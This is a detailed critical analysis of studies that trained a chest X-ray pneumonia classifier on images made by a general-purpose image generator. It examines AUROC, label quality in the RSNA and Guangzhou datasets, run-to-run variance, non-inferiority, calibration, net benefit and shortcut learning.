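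The near-perfect score on generated images may have more to do with the generator than with the classifier. Guided only by the word "healthy" or "pneumonia", Nano Banana probably drew a typical example of each. Real patients include people with early pneumonia that barely shows and healthy people whose lungs look hazy. If the generator leaves out these borderline cases, its two groups differ more than the real ones do and are easy to tell apart. The classifier would also have few difficult images to learn from. Once it gives every training image a probability close to the correct answer, the loss is almost zero and the weights hardly change.

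The kidney scans in the 2026 study offer some support for this. An expert rated Nano Banana's normal scans 4.92 out of 5 for plausibility but those with kidney stones only 3.40. The comments on the weaker images mainly described stones that were too round or looked fake, and such stones are easy to spot. The classifier's high score on the chest X-rays could also have come from similar images in the same batch or an unintended difference between the two groups.

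A high score on generated images is a poor guide to performance on real ones. Peng and colleagues also trained a classifier on generated photographs of the eye to recognise a detached retina. It scored 0.995 on generated images, 0.963 on a public collection of real photographs and 0.663 on a private one. The private collection seems difficult in general, since a specialised eye model scored only 0.628 on it, but no one could have predicted the drop from the score on generated images.

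### In what sense the training was "only" synthetic

The researchers used only synthetic images to fine-tune the classifier and choose its final version, but the network had already trained on 1.28 million labeled real photographs, about 5,800 for each generated X-ray. Information from real patients presumably also reached it indirectly, through the generator's training. A stricter experiment would start ResNet-50 from random weights and train it on the 220 generated X-rays alone. Peng and colleagues did not report such an experiment, and the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier would do much worse.

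## What the score of 0.923 measures, and on which X-rays

The RSNA test set contains 6,012 X-rays with a lung opacity, which Peng and colleagues counted as pneumonia, and 8,851 normal ones. Matching each pneumonia X-ray with each normal one gives 53,212,212 pairs. An AUROC of 0.923 means that the classifier scored the pneumonia X-ray higher in about 49.1 million of these pairs and the normal X-ray higher in the other 4.1 million.

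### Ranking and accuracy

Unlike accuracy, AUROC measures how often a classifier scores a pneumonia image above a healthy one. Suppose it gives three pneumonia images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy images scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pneumonia image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the pair with 0.4 for pneumonia and 0.6 for healthy, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

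Accuracy depends on the threshold above which an image counts as pneumonia. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses one pneumonia image and wrongly flags one healthy image, so it gets four of the six right, or 67%. With a threshold of 0.35 or 0.65, it gets five right, or 83%. If all six scores were half as large, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag no images and the accuracy would drop to 50%. So a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the scores are calibrated, for example that a score of 0.9 means a 90% risk of pneumonia.

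AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity, the share of pneumonia images flagged, against the share of healthy images wrongly flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one healthy image, in which the detector scores the pneumonia image higher. The area covers every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use, such as one that flags half of all healthy people.

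Peng and colleagues don't report a threshold for the trained classifier in the 2025 study, so the classifier has no published accuracy. The only accuracies in the paper are for the K-means clusters, which need no threshold. An accuracy would be hard to interpret without knowing the mix of healthy patients and patients with pneumonia. A program that labeled every RSNA image healthy would be right 60% of the time, and one that labeled every Guangzhou image pneumonia would be right 73% of the time.

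Once a classifier has a threshold, we can count its missed cases and false alarms separately. *A Comparative Study of GAN-Based Deep Learning Models for Pneumonia Detection* gives these counts for two classifiers, each tested on 150 Guangzhou X-rays with pneumonia and 150 without. A custom-built network missed 11 cases of pneumonia and wrongly flagged 36 healthy children, while MobileNetV2, a small ready-made network, missed 19 and wrongly flagged 17. MobileNetV2 was more accurate, at 88% against 84%, but a doctor mainly worried about missing pneumonia might prefer the custom-built network.

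Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the field's reliance on AUROC because it hides this choice. They note that a missed pneumonia can delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics and extra costs.

### What 0.923 could mean for patients

With an added assumption, the AUROC can give a rough idea of how often the classifier would be right. Suppose that the scores of the pneumonia images and those of the healthy images each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that both curves have the same width. Let d be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

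AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.923 gives d ≈ 2.02. If the threshold lies halfway between the two centres, the sensitivity equals the specificity, the share of healthy images correctly left unflagged. Both are Φ(d/2), or about 84%. On the RSNA mix of patients, no other threshold would raise the accuracy above about 85%. Under this assumption, then, reading 0.923 as "92.3% accurate" would overstate the accuracy considerably. The real scores may not follow bell curves, so these numbers are only an illustration.

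Doctors also need to know how many of the flagged patients really have pneumonia. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About 40% of patients in the RSNA test set have pneumonia. For every 1,000 patients, a classifier with 84% sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag about 337 of the 400 with pneumonia and wrongly flag about 94 of the 600 without it. About 78% of its positive results would be correct.

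If only 5% of patients had pneumonia, the same classifier would find about 42 of the 50 cases in every 1,000 patients and raise about 149 false alarms, so only about 22% of its positive results would be right. About 99% of its negative results would be right, but calling every patient negative would already be right 95% of the time.

Under the same assumption, lowering the threshold to find 95% of cases would wrongly flag about 36% of healthy patients. At a prevalence of 5%, only about one in eight positive results would then be correct.

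### The results on the two collections

The main results of the 2025 study are for the classifier trained on cropped images:

| Test images | Pneumonia | Healthy | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPR (95% interval) | AUPR expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 6,012 | 8,851 | 0.923 (0.919–0.927) | 0.900 (0.894–0.907) | 0.40 |
| Guangzhou | 4,273 | 1,583 | 0.824 (0.810–0.836) | 0.913 (0.904–0.922) | 0.73 |

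The researchers also fine-tuned the same network on 300 X-rays made by RoentGen-v2, the successor to RoentGen. In the 2025 study, this classifier scored lower on both collections than the one trained on cropped Nano Banana images, but in the 2026 repeat it scored higher on the RSNA images.

The classifier ranked the Guangzhou images much less well than the RSNA images, but its AUPR on them is slightly higher because a larger share of the Guangzhou patients are ill. AUPR depends on precision, also called positive predictive value, which rises with that share.

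In the bell-curve illustration, an AUROC of 0.824 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 74%, clearly worse than the 84% for the RSNA images. But about 89% of the positive results in Guangzhou would be right, compared with 78% in the RSNA set, because there are so few healthy children in Guangzhou to flag by mistake.

One way to allow for the mix is to calculate how much of the gap between chance and a perfect AUPR the classifier closed. It closed about 83% of the gap on the RSNA images and 68% on the Guangzhou images, which resolves the apparent contradiction.

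### What the narrow intervals leave out

The RSNA interval, from 0.919 to 0.927, looks very precise. Peng and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. A program draws 14,863 images at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some images appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score for this new set, and does this 1,000 times in all. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores.

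All 1,000 scores come from one trained classifier, so the interval does not include the variation between training runs. The interval from the 2026 study's ten runs is about eight times as wide and lies entirely below 0.923.

The 2025 interval is probably too narrow, even as a measure of how much the score could vary by chance with the choice of test images. Bootstrapping single images treats each one as independent, but many of the RSNA X-rays come from the same patients. The full collection of 30,000 X-rays comes from only 12,274 patients, one of whom contributed 75. A classifier that misjudges an unusual chest once will probably misjudge it again in the patient's other X-rays. Resampling patients instead of images would have avoided this problem, though the interval would still have covered only one training run.

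### How radiologists labelled the RSNA images

The RSNA images come from ChestX-ray14, a large archive from the US National Institutes of Health. A program had labelled that archive by searching radiologists' written reports for the names of findings. Such programs can record a finding that the report rules out. Rafferty and Rajan show an example from a different archive, in which an automatic labeller marked a report as pneumonia even though it concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

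For the 2018 competition, radiologists therefore relabelled part of the archive. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) chose 30,000 X-rays, as they describe in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*. Half carried an old label that suggested pneumonia, a quarter were labelled "no findings", and a quarter had some other label. The share of pneumonia in the collection therefore reflects the organisers' choice, not how common the disease was among the hospital's patients.

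Eighteen radiologists from 16 academic institutions, averaging 10.6 years of experience, read the images on their own computers. They saw a single frontal X-ray of each patient, without a side view, earlier X-rays or information about symptoms. They were told to assume that the patient had a cough and fever, to draw a box around any area that could be pneumonia, and to rate the probability as low, medium or high. They were also told to ignore obvious masses, nodules and collapsed lobes.

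These instructions should have removed some of the opacities with other causes, but not those that look the same as pneumonia on an X-ray. Nobody compared the labels with the patients' final diagnoses, so 0.923 measures how well the classifier agrees with radiologists who looked at the same X-rays.

Three radiologists read each of 4,527 X-rays, and they disagreed enough on 1,380 of these (30%) that another specialist had to decide. Either no label had a majority or only one radiologist had marked a particular area. Nearly all X-rays outside the 4,527 had a single reader.

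Peng and colleagues probably didn't use the best-checked images in the collection, the 3,000 triple-read ones that the organisers set aside to judge the competition. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) count 26,684 images in the competition's public release, about 3,000 fewer than in the full collection. Of these, 6,012 show pneumonia, exactly the number that Peng and colleagues have. Peng and colleagues write that they combined the training and test images, but these figures suggest that the 3,000 were missing.

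Wrong labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose that 5% of the "pneumonia" images were really healthy and 5% of the "healthy" ones showed pneumonia, and that these errors were random. Even a perfect classifier would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.95, and a measured 0.923 would correspond to a true 0.97. Labelling errors are not random, though, because radiologists make most of them on images that are hard to read. The classifier may also do badly on those images, or it may repeat the radiologists' mistakes and have them counted as correct.

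### The 11,821 X-rays left out of the test

The competition's three categories were "Lung Opacity", "Normal" and "No Lung Opacity / Not Normal". Peng and colleagues left out the third, which contains 11,821 X-rays, or 44% of the public release. It covers patients whose X-rays are abnormal but show no opacity that looks like pneumonia. A hospital would have to distinguish these patients from pneumonia patients every day.

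The third category also contains some of the least certain cases of pneumonia. If the only mark on an X-ray was a box that the reader had rated "low probability", Shih and colleagues removed the box and moved the image to "Not Normal". Leaving out this category therefore made the test easier, because it removed both sick patients without pneumonia and patients whose pneumonia was in doubt. The detector only had to distinguish fairly clear opacities from normal lungs.

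Peng and colleagues don't report how the classifier scores the missing abnormal images. If these counted as "not pneumonia", they would make up 57% of that group, and the overall AUROC would be an average of the AUROCs against normal and abnormal images, weighted by the number of each. If the classifier ranked a pneumonia image above an abnormal one 75% of the time, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.923 to about 0.82. The 75% is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

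Results from other classifiers also suggest that the choice of images strongly affects the score. According to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a well-known network, CheXNet, scored only 0.768 for pneumonia on ChestX-ray14, the archive from which the RSNA images come, but did better than the radiologists it was compared with, who scored 0.71. CheXNet had to pick out pneumonia among fourteen kinds of findings, and its test used different labels, so the scores of 0.923 and 0.768 don't show that a network trained on 220 generated images is better than CheXNet.

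Including the third category would also have changed the AUPR. The share of pneumonia images would have fallen from 40% to 23%, so even a classifier with the same AUROC would have had lower precision.

### Differences outside the lungs

Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found a different fault in the RSNA collection. They had noticed that networks trained to detect pneumonia seemed to rely on parts of the image outside the lungs. They took 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 others from each of three collections, used a program to separate the lungs from the background, and compared the grey levels. In the RSNA images, the backgrounds alone fell into groups that were mostly pneumonia or mostly not, while the lungs differed less. The backgrounds in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, showed no obvious difference between pneumonia images and the others.

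One possible cause, which the researchers mention, is that hospitals use different machines for patients who probably have the disease and those who probably don't. The direction of the X-ray beam may also contribute. Nearly half of the 30,000 X-rays were taken from front to back, the usual method for patients too ill to stand.

This problem is more serious for a network trained on RSNA images than for one only tested on them. The classifier trained on Nano Banana's images could not have learned the RSNA backgrounds. They could still have raised its score if Nano Banana also drew its pneumonia patients as if they were lying in bed, with a similar difference in the background.

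### The Guangzhou children

The second collection contains 5,856 X-rays of children aged one to five at the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, all taken from front to back. According to *Chest X-Ray Images (Pediatric Pneumonia)*, a public description of the collection, the hospital took them as part of routine care, and the team that assembled them first removed all low-quality or unreadable scans. A classifier in use would also have to process such scans.

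According to *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, the third doctor checked the first two doctors' labels only for the 624 images of the original test set, 11% of the total. The paper also notes that nobody knows whether the doctors used clinical information besides the X-rays. This matters because experts often disagree about pneumonia in children. *Study protocol and design for the assessment of paediatric pneumonia* cites such disagreements as the reason for using several readers who are trained by a World Health Organization panel and can't see one another's labels.

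The labels separate bacterial from viral pneumonia. *Weakly Labeled Data Augmentation for Deep Learning* gives 2,780 bacterial and 1,493 viral cases, so 35% of the pneumonia images show viral infections, which more often appear as a diffuse haze. Peng and colleagues combined the two kinds, but scoring them separately would have been a simple way to check whether the classifier misses diffuse disease.

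The Guangzhou dataset has no category for children with other lung problems, so the classifier only had to tell pneumonia from normal lungs, as in the RSNA test. The lack of "not normal" images therefore can't explain why it did so much worse on the Guangzhou X-rays.

The two groups also differ in image size. *Identification of pneumonia on chest x-ray images through machine learning* (2023) reports that the sides of the normal images range from 496 to 2,916 pixels, whereas some pneumonia images have a side of only 127 pixels. Resizing to the network's 224 by 224 pixels therefore enlarged the smallest images in at least one direction and probably blurred them. A network trained on this collection could learn to treat blur as a sign of pneumonia. The detector trained on generated images could not have learned that from this collection, but blur may still have shifted its scores, and it's hard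 to say in which direction.

Both collections have been public for years. Kermany posted the Guangzhou images in January 2018 (*Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*), so Nano Banana's training data may include them.

The most obvious mismatch between the training and test X-rays is age. Peng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the generated X-rays show adults and that testing on young children may limit how well the result applies to other patients. In a toddler's chest, the heart takes up more of the width, and the thymus, a gland that shrinks later in childhood, can appear as a pale area beside the heart. A classifier trained only on adult X-rays might mistake either for disease.

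It is unknown how much of the drop from 0.923 to 0.824 comes from age, because the hospital, equipment and labelling also changed. The RSNA collection could help separate these causes. Rafferty and Rajan describe its parent archive as containing only adults, but Shih and colleagues count 1,639 X-rays of minors among the 30,000, and the files include each patient's age. Peng and colleagues could score minors and adults separately, with the same labelling method for both, but they haven't published such a comparison.

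## The repeat with a control trained on real X-rays

An AUROC of 0.923 from training on 220 generated X-rays is hard to judge without knowing what 220 real ones would have achieved. If real X-rays had given 0.97, for example, the generated ones would be a poor substitute. In 2025, Peng and colleagues had no such control and compared Nano Banana only with another generator, RoentGen-v2. They also published scores for only one selected classifier, so readers could not tell how much of the result was due to a lucky training run.

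### Ten runs and a matched set of real X-rays

For the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues trained the classifier ten times, each with a different random seed. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices during training. The rest of the published method is the same as in 2025.

They then trained the same network with the same settings on real X-rays from CheXpert, Stanford's public archive. For each of the ten runs, they drew a new random sample with as many X-rays as the generated training set, half with pneumonia and half healthy. Neither test collection comes from Stanford, so both kinds of classifier were tested on X-rays from hospitals that were not in their training data.

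The equal numbers matter because a classifier often improves with more images or more training, wherever the images come from. In *Disentangling dataset size from synthetic diversity in tuberculosis chest X-ray classification*, adding generated X-rays to real ones worked no better than duplicating real ones to reach the same total. Without the duplication control, any gain from the larger training set could have looked like a benefit of the generator.

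The CheXpert control also has a weakness in its labels. A program assigned them by searching radiologists' reports, and it marked some findings as uncertain. Peng and colleagues don't explain how they handled the uncertain findings or mention any check of the labels. Some of the "pneumonia" X-rays in the control probably showed no pneumonia, which would have made the classifiers trained on them less accurate. Classifiers trained on real X-rays labeled by radiologists might have done better.

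### Real X-rays scored higher on both collections

| Test images | Training images | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | Generated, cropped | 0.877 (0.843–0.910) | 0.836 (0.795–0.877) |
| RSNA | Real (CheXpert) | 0.908 (0.891–0.925) | 0.873 (0.851–0.895) |
| Guangzhou | Generated, cropped | 0.792 (0.747–0.837) | 0.902 (0.879–0.925) |
| Guangzhou | Real (CheXpert) | 0.845 (0.812–0.877) | 0.927 (0.909–0.944) |

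Out of 100 random pairs of RSNA images, the classifiers trained on generated X-rays put about 12 in the wrong order, compared with 9 for those trained on real X-rays. For Guangzhou, the figures are about 21 and 16. On both collections, training on generated images led to about a third more ranking errors.

The same scores look better for Nano Banana when measured from the chance level of 0.5. On the RSNA images, the detector trained on real X-rays scored 0.408 above chance and the one trained on generated X-rays scored 0.377 above, or 92% as much. On the Guangzhou images, the share was 85%. This is a good result for a method that needs no patient data from its user.

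The AUPR differences are in the same direction but add little independent evidence, since they come from the same classifiers and test images. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, do not recommend AUPR for medical use. They object that it ignores healthy patients who were correctly cleared, depends on how common the disease is and has no clear interpretation.

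Most of the CheXpert patients were probably adults, so the Guangzhou children would have been about as unfamiliar to the control as to the other classifiers. The control's score also fell on the Guangzhou X-rays, from 0.908 to 0.845. The drop between the two test collections was 0.063 with real training images and 0.085 with generated ones, so most of it is not peculiar to generated images.

### From 0.923 to 0.877

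Peng and colleagues don't explain why their best-known score fell by 0.046. The most likely reason is that the new score is an average of ten runs rather than the result of a single good one.

The 2025 team's 0.923 lies well outside the 2026 interval, but that interval almost certainly describes the uncertainty of the ten-run average rather than the range of individual runs. If individual runs had varied so little, the difference between real and generated images would have been clearly significant, and Peng and colleagues report that it was not. The interval's width implies that individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Roughly one run in six would then reach 0.923 or more, so the 2025 team needed only moderate luck.

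Other medical classifiers show the same pattern. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Its AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.961 over five seeds, with a mean of 0.934. The main results table shows the highest of the five runs, but the developers recommend using the mean as the expected performance.

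Scores can vary more between runs when the test images come from a different source than the training images. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports four runs of a classifier that grades eye disease. Its agreement with the correct grades had a standard deviation across runs of 0.009 on images from the collection it was trained on, but 0.057 on images from another collection. The main run was again the most favourable of the four on the outside images. A nearly constant score on images like those used in training, such as the 0.994 on Nano Banana's own X-rays, therefore doesn't show that the score on real patients is stable.

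The better estimate for this method is 0.877. The old 0.923 came from one lucky run, while the new control's 0.908 is an average, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that generated X-rays work better for training than real ones.

### Why the intervals grew

The RSNA interval is about eight times as wide as in 2025, and the Guangzhou interval is about three and a half times as wide (0.090, up from 0.026).

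The two studies answer different questions. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish uncertainty about an already trained model from uncertainty about the training procedure. A hospital about to install a finished classifier needs the first kind, because it won't retrain the model and wants to know how the model's score would vary with other patients. Someone deciding whether to train on Nano Banana's images needs the second, because their own training run will turn out differently.

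The first kind of interval narrows as the test set grows, typically with the square root of the number of images. The RSNA set is so large that very little of this uncertainty remains. Nearly all of the 2026 interval comes from variation between training runs, which more test images would not reduce.

Even the wide interval does not cover all the uncertainty. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), a study that also retrained a detector with several seeds, explains that an interval over repeated runs omits uncertainty from the choice of test photographs and from how the data are divided. The choice of test images hardly matters here, because there are 14,863 of them. The division of the data is a more serious concern, because Peng and colleagues used the same generated X-rays in all ten runs. Another 300 images from the same prompt might train a better or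 worse classifier, and the interval does not account for that.

### A fixed set against fresh samples

Peng and colleagues point out that every run on generated images used the same set, while every run on real images used a new sample from CheXpert. Over ten runs, the control drew on up to 2,200 different X-rays, compared with 220 generated ones.

This gave no single control classifier an advantage, since each still learned from 220 images. But the control's average of 0.908 estimates the score from training on a typical sample of 220 CheXpert X-rays, while the 0.877 average applies to one particular batch from Nano Banana.

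The fresh samples should also make the control's scores vary more. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each random element of training contributed to the variation in five tasks. Redrawing the data was the largest source. Changing the starting weights and changing the order of the images each generally caused less than half as much variance.

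The chest X-rays gave the opposite result. The control's interval is about half as wide as the Nano Banana detector's on the RSNA images and about 30% narrower on the Guangzhou images, even though the control's runs had an additional source of variation. Training on Nano Banana's X-rays must therefore be considerably less stable, possibly because the generated groups are so easy to separate. If a network can sort its training images almost perfectly by any of several features, chance may decide which one it uses, and only some of those features work on real patients. Peng and colleagues have not tested this, but they could compare the ten classifiers' scores on the same patients to see whether the weak runs make different mistakes from the strong ones.

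### What "comparable" means here

Peng and colleagues describe the two kinds of training as comparable because the differences in score were not statistically significant, but that does not establish that they perform equally well.

A significance test assumes there is no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If that would happen in fewer than 5% of cases, researchers usually reject the assumption. Otherwise, they have failed to show a difference, which may be because there is none or because they made too few measurements. Two runs of each kind would almost never give a significant result, however bad the generated images were.

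Medical studies have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies published between 1992 and 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference.

Researchers who want to show that something cheaper or simpler is good enough use a non-inferiority test. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler operation that a surgeon expects to work about as well as the standard one. Generated X-rays are in a similar position. The researchers first choose a margin M, the largest loss they would accept. They then test the assumption that the new method is worse by at least M, which *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic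 studies* writes for AUROC as

AUROC(standard) − AUROC(new) ≥ M

Researchers can call a new method non-inferior only if the data rule out that it is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This puts the burden of proof on the new method, so a small or noisy experiment counts against it. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used a margin of 0.05 to test whether radiologists would detect breast cancer just as well if software first removed the mammograms that looked normal.

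Peng and colleagues did not set a margin, and they acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to establish non-inferiority. A rough calculation shows how far the data are from doing so. If the runs on real and generated images are independent, the half-widths of their intervals combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

- RSNA: the difference is 0.031 in favour of real X-rays, with an interval from about −0.007 to 0.069.
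- Guangzhou: the difference is 0.053 in favour of real X-rays, with an interval from about −0.003 to 0.109.

Both intervals barely include zero, which is consistent with the reported lack of significance. Both also extend well past 0.05, so the generated X-rays would have failed a test that used the mammography study's margin. The data are compatible with no difference and with a loss of 0.07 or even 0.11.

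The best estimate is that training on real X-rays is better by 0.03 to 0.05. Real X-rays did better on both collections, which strengthens the finding, but less than two separate experiments would, because both results come from the same classifiers. The finding also agrees with the wider literature, in which Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that synthetic-only training generally did worse than training on real data.

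Publishing the twenty individual scores for each collection would let readers see whether most runs on generated images fell slightly short or a few failed badly and pulled down the average. If most fell slightly short, that would suggest the images lack something. If only a few failed, a remedy could be to train several classifiers and discard the bad ones, although identifying those would take some real X-rays.

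### The reversal on RoentGen-v2

In the 2025 study, Peng and colleagues got better results on both test collections with Nano Banana's cropped images than with 300 X-rays from a public set made with RoentGen-v2. Nano Banana, a general-purpose product anyone can use, had apparently produced better training images than a model built for chest X-rays.

In the 2026 study, RoentGen-v2's images performed about as well as Nano Banana's on the Guangzhou X-rays and better on the RSNA X-rays. Peng and colleagues report this in a sentence of the supplementary material and don't mention that it reverses their earlier finding that Nano Banana's images performed better.

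The fall in Nano Banana's average cannot be the whole explanation, because RoentGen-v2's score also rose on at least one collection. In 2025, the classifier trained on raw Nano Banana images beat the RoentGen-v2 classifier on one collection and did worse on the other, but the text doesn't specify which. If it did better on the RSNA images, RoentGen-v2 scored below 0.853 there in 2025 and must have risen above 0.877 in 2026. If it did better on the Guangzhou images, RoentGen-v2 scored below 0.686 there and must have risen to near 0.792. The first comparison therefore probably combined a good run for Nano Banana with a poor run for RoentGen-v2. The team may also have picked a different 300 RoentGen-v2 images the second time.

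Such reversals are a known risk. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes that variation between runs can change how models rank and invalidate conclusions from single runs, especially on benchmarks of modest size. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025), an analysis of 347 publications, found that researchers often claim to outperform other methods based on average scores alone. Peng and colleagues did report intervals in 2025, but these came from single runs, so readers could not tell from them that the order might change.

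The 2026 comparison is better founded but not final either. Peng and colleagues used "the same fine-tuning protocol" for RoentGen-v2, but they don't explicitly say that they repeated it ten times, and they don't describe how they selected the 300 images.

### Calibration

Everything so far concerns ranking. Doctors also need calibrated probabilities, which means that if a model gives a group of patients a risk of about 80%, about 80% of them should have the disease.

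Van Calster and colleagues give a real example of a model that ranks well but is poorly calibrated. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but its risk estimates were too low on average. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than the estimates added up to.

Researchers usually check calibration with a plot. They sort patients by predicted probability, divide them into groups, often ten of equal size, and plot the share of each group that has the disease against the group's average prediction. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The model overestimates the risk where points fall below the diagonal and underestimates it where they fall above.

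Peng and colleagues found that, on the Guangzhou images, classifiers trained on generated X-rays were better calibrated than those trained on real ones. The reverse was generally true on the RSNA images.

The different shares of sick patients may explain this. Both training sets were half pneumonia and half healthy, but 40% of patients in the RSNA set are sick and 73% in the Guangzhou set. A classifier that tends to give high probabilities will therefore overestimate risk on the RSNA set and be about right on the Guangzhou set. This fits with Peng and colleagues' report that synthetic-only training tended to overestimate risk in the group of tests that includes RSNA. The kidney scans fit less well, because the classifier trained on generated images was better calibrated there even though only 21% of the scans showed stones.

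If this explanation is correct, the good result on the Guangzhou children is partly a coincidence. The classifier tends to give high probabilities, which happened to suit a collection in which nearly three quarters of the patients were ill. The same tendency would be a fault in an ordinary clinic, where far fewer patients are ill.

Before drawing the plots, the team averaged each patient's probability over the ten runs, at least for the Guangzhou images. When ten overconfident classifiers disagree about a patient, their average is nearer the middle and looks less confident than any of them. A hospital that installed only one classifier would not get this benefit. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a comparison of medical image models, found that some models' calibration changed considerably from seed to seed. Averaging may also have improved the control's calibration more than its AUROC, because it combined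 classifiers trained on ten different samples of real X-rays.

### Net benefit

Calibration matters most when a probability leads to a decision, such as whether to give antibiotics. Decision-curve analysis compares the useful treatments that result from a model with the unnecessary ones. Doctors first choose a threshold t, the risk above which they would treat. The net benefit is then

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

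where TP is the number of patients correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged and n the number of all patients. The factor t/(1 − t) sets the price of a false alarm. A doctor who treats at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false alarm costs a ninth as much as a correct treatment gains.

ADNEX again provides real numbers. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones:

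NB = 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) ≈ 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

We should compare that figure with what doctors could achieve without a model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating all 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9), or about 0.428. ADNEX's net benefit is about 0.014 higher than that of treating everyone, equivalent to correctly treating 14 more women per 1,000 with no additional false alarms. A decision curve plots this comparison for every threshold that doctors might reasonably choose.

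*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two checks. A model is better than treating nobody if the share of flagged patients who are ill exceeds the threshold, and better than treating everybody if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it. ADNEX passes both checks at a 10% threshold, since 72% of the flagged women and 6% of the unflagged women had malignant tumours.

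These checks also show how poor calibration does harm. If a classifier overestimates risk, it flags healthy people for treatment, and at high thresholds it may flag so many that treating nobody would have been better. If it underestimates risk, it leaves sick people untreated, and at low thresholds treating everybody may have been better.

Peng and colleagues' decision curves differ by dataset, as their calibration plots do. On the Guangzhou images, the classifiers trained on generated X-rays had a higher net benefit than either "treat all" or "treat none" at every threshold shown. On the RSNA images, classifiers trained on real X-rays generally had a higher net benefit than those trained on generated ones.

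The Guangzhou result is less impressive than it sounds at low thresholds. With 73% of the children ill, treating all of them already has a net benefit of about 0.70 at a threshold of 10%, and even a perfect classifier could reach only 0.73. In a clinic where 5% of patients had pneumonia, treating everyone at the same threshold would have a net benefit of about −0.06, so the main comparison for the classifier would be with treating nobody. Peng and colleagues advise against comparing net benefit between collections for this reason, and they leave clinicians to choose a sensible range of thresholds.

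Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Van Calster and colleagues improved ADNEX's probabilities with a simple formula that adjusted them without changing the order of the patients or the AUROC. But they fitted the formula on women whose diagnosis they already knew. A hospital correcting a classifier trained only on Nano Banana's images would likewise need labelled X-rays of its own patients.

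## What the classifier looked at, and what the generator may have seen

A high AUROC doesn't show which parts of the image a classifier uses. X-ray classifiers are known to rely on shortcuts, which are features that separate the groups in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

The standard example also concerns pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. On X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training,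 it was 0.815.

The high combined score came largely from recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both sites. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

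Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They took 10,000 patients from each site and kept the overall share of pneumonia at 5%. When both sites had the same share, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those sites and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When they put nearly all the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on new images from the same two sites but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images.

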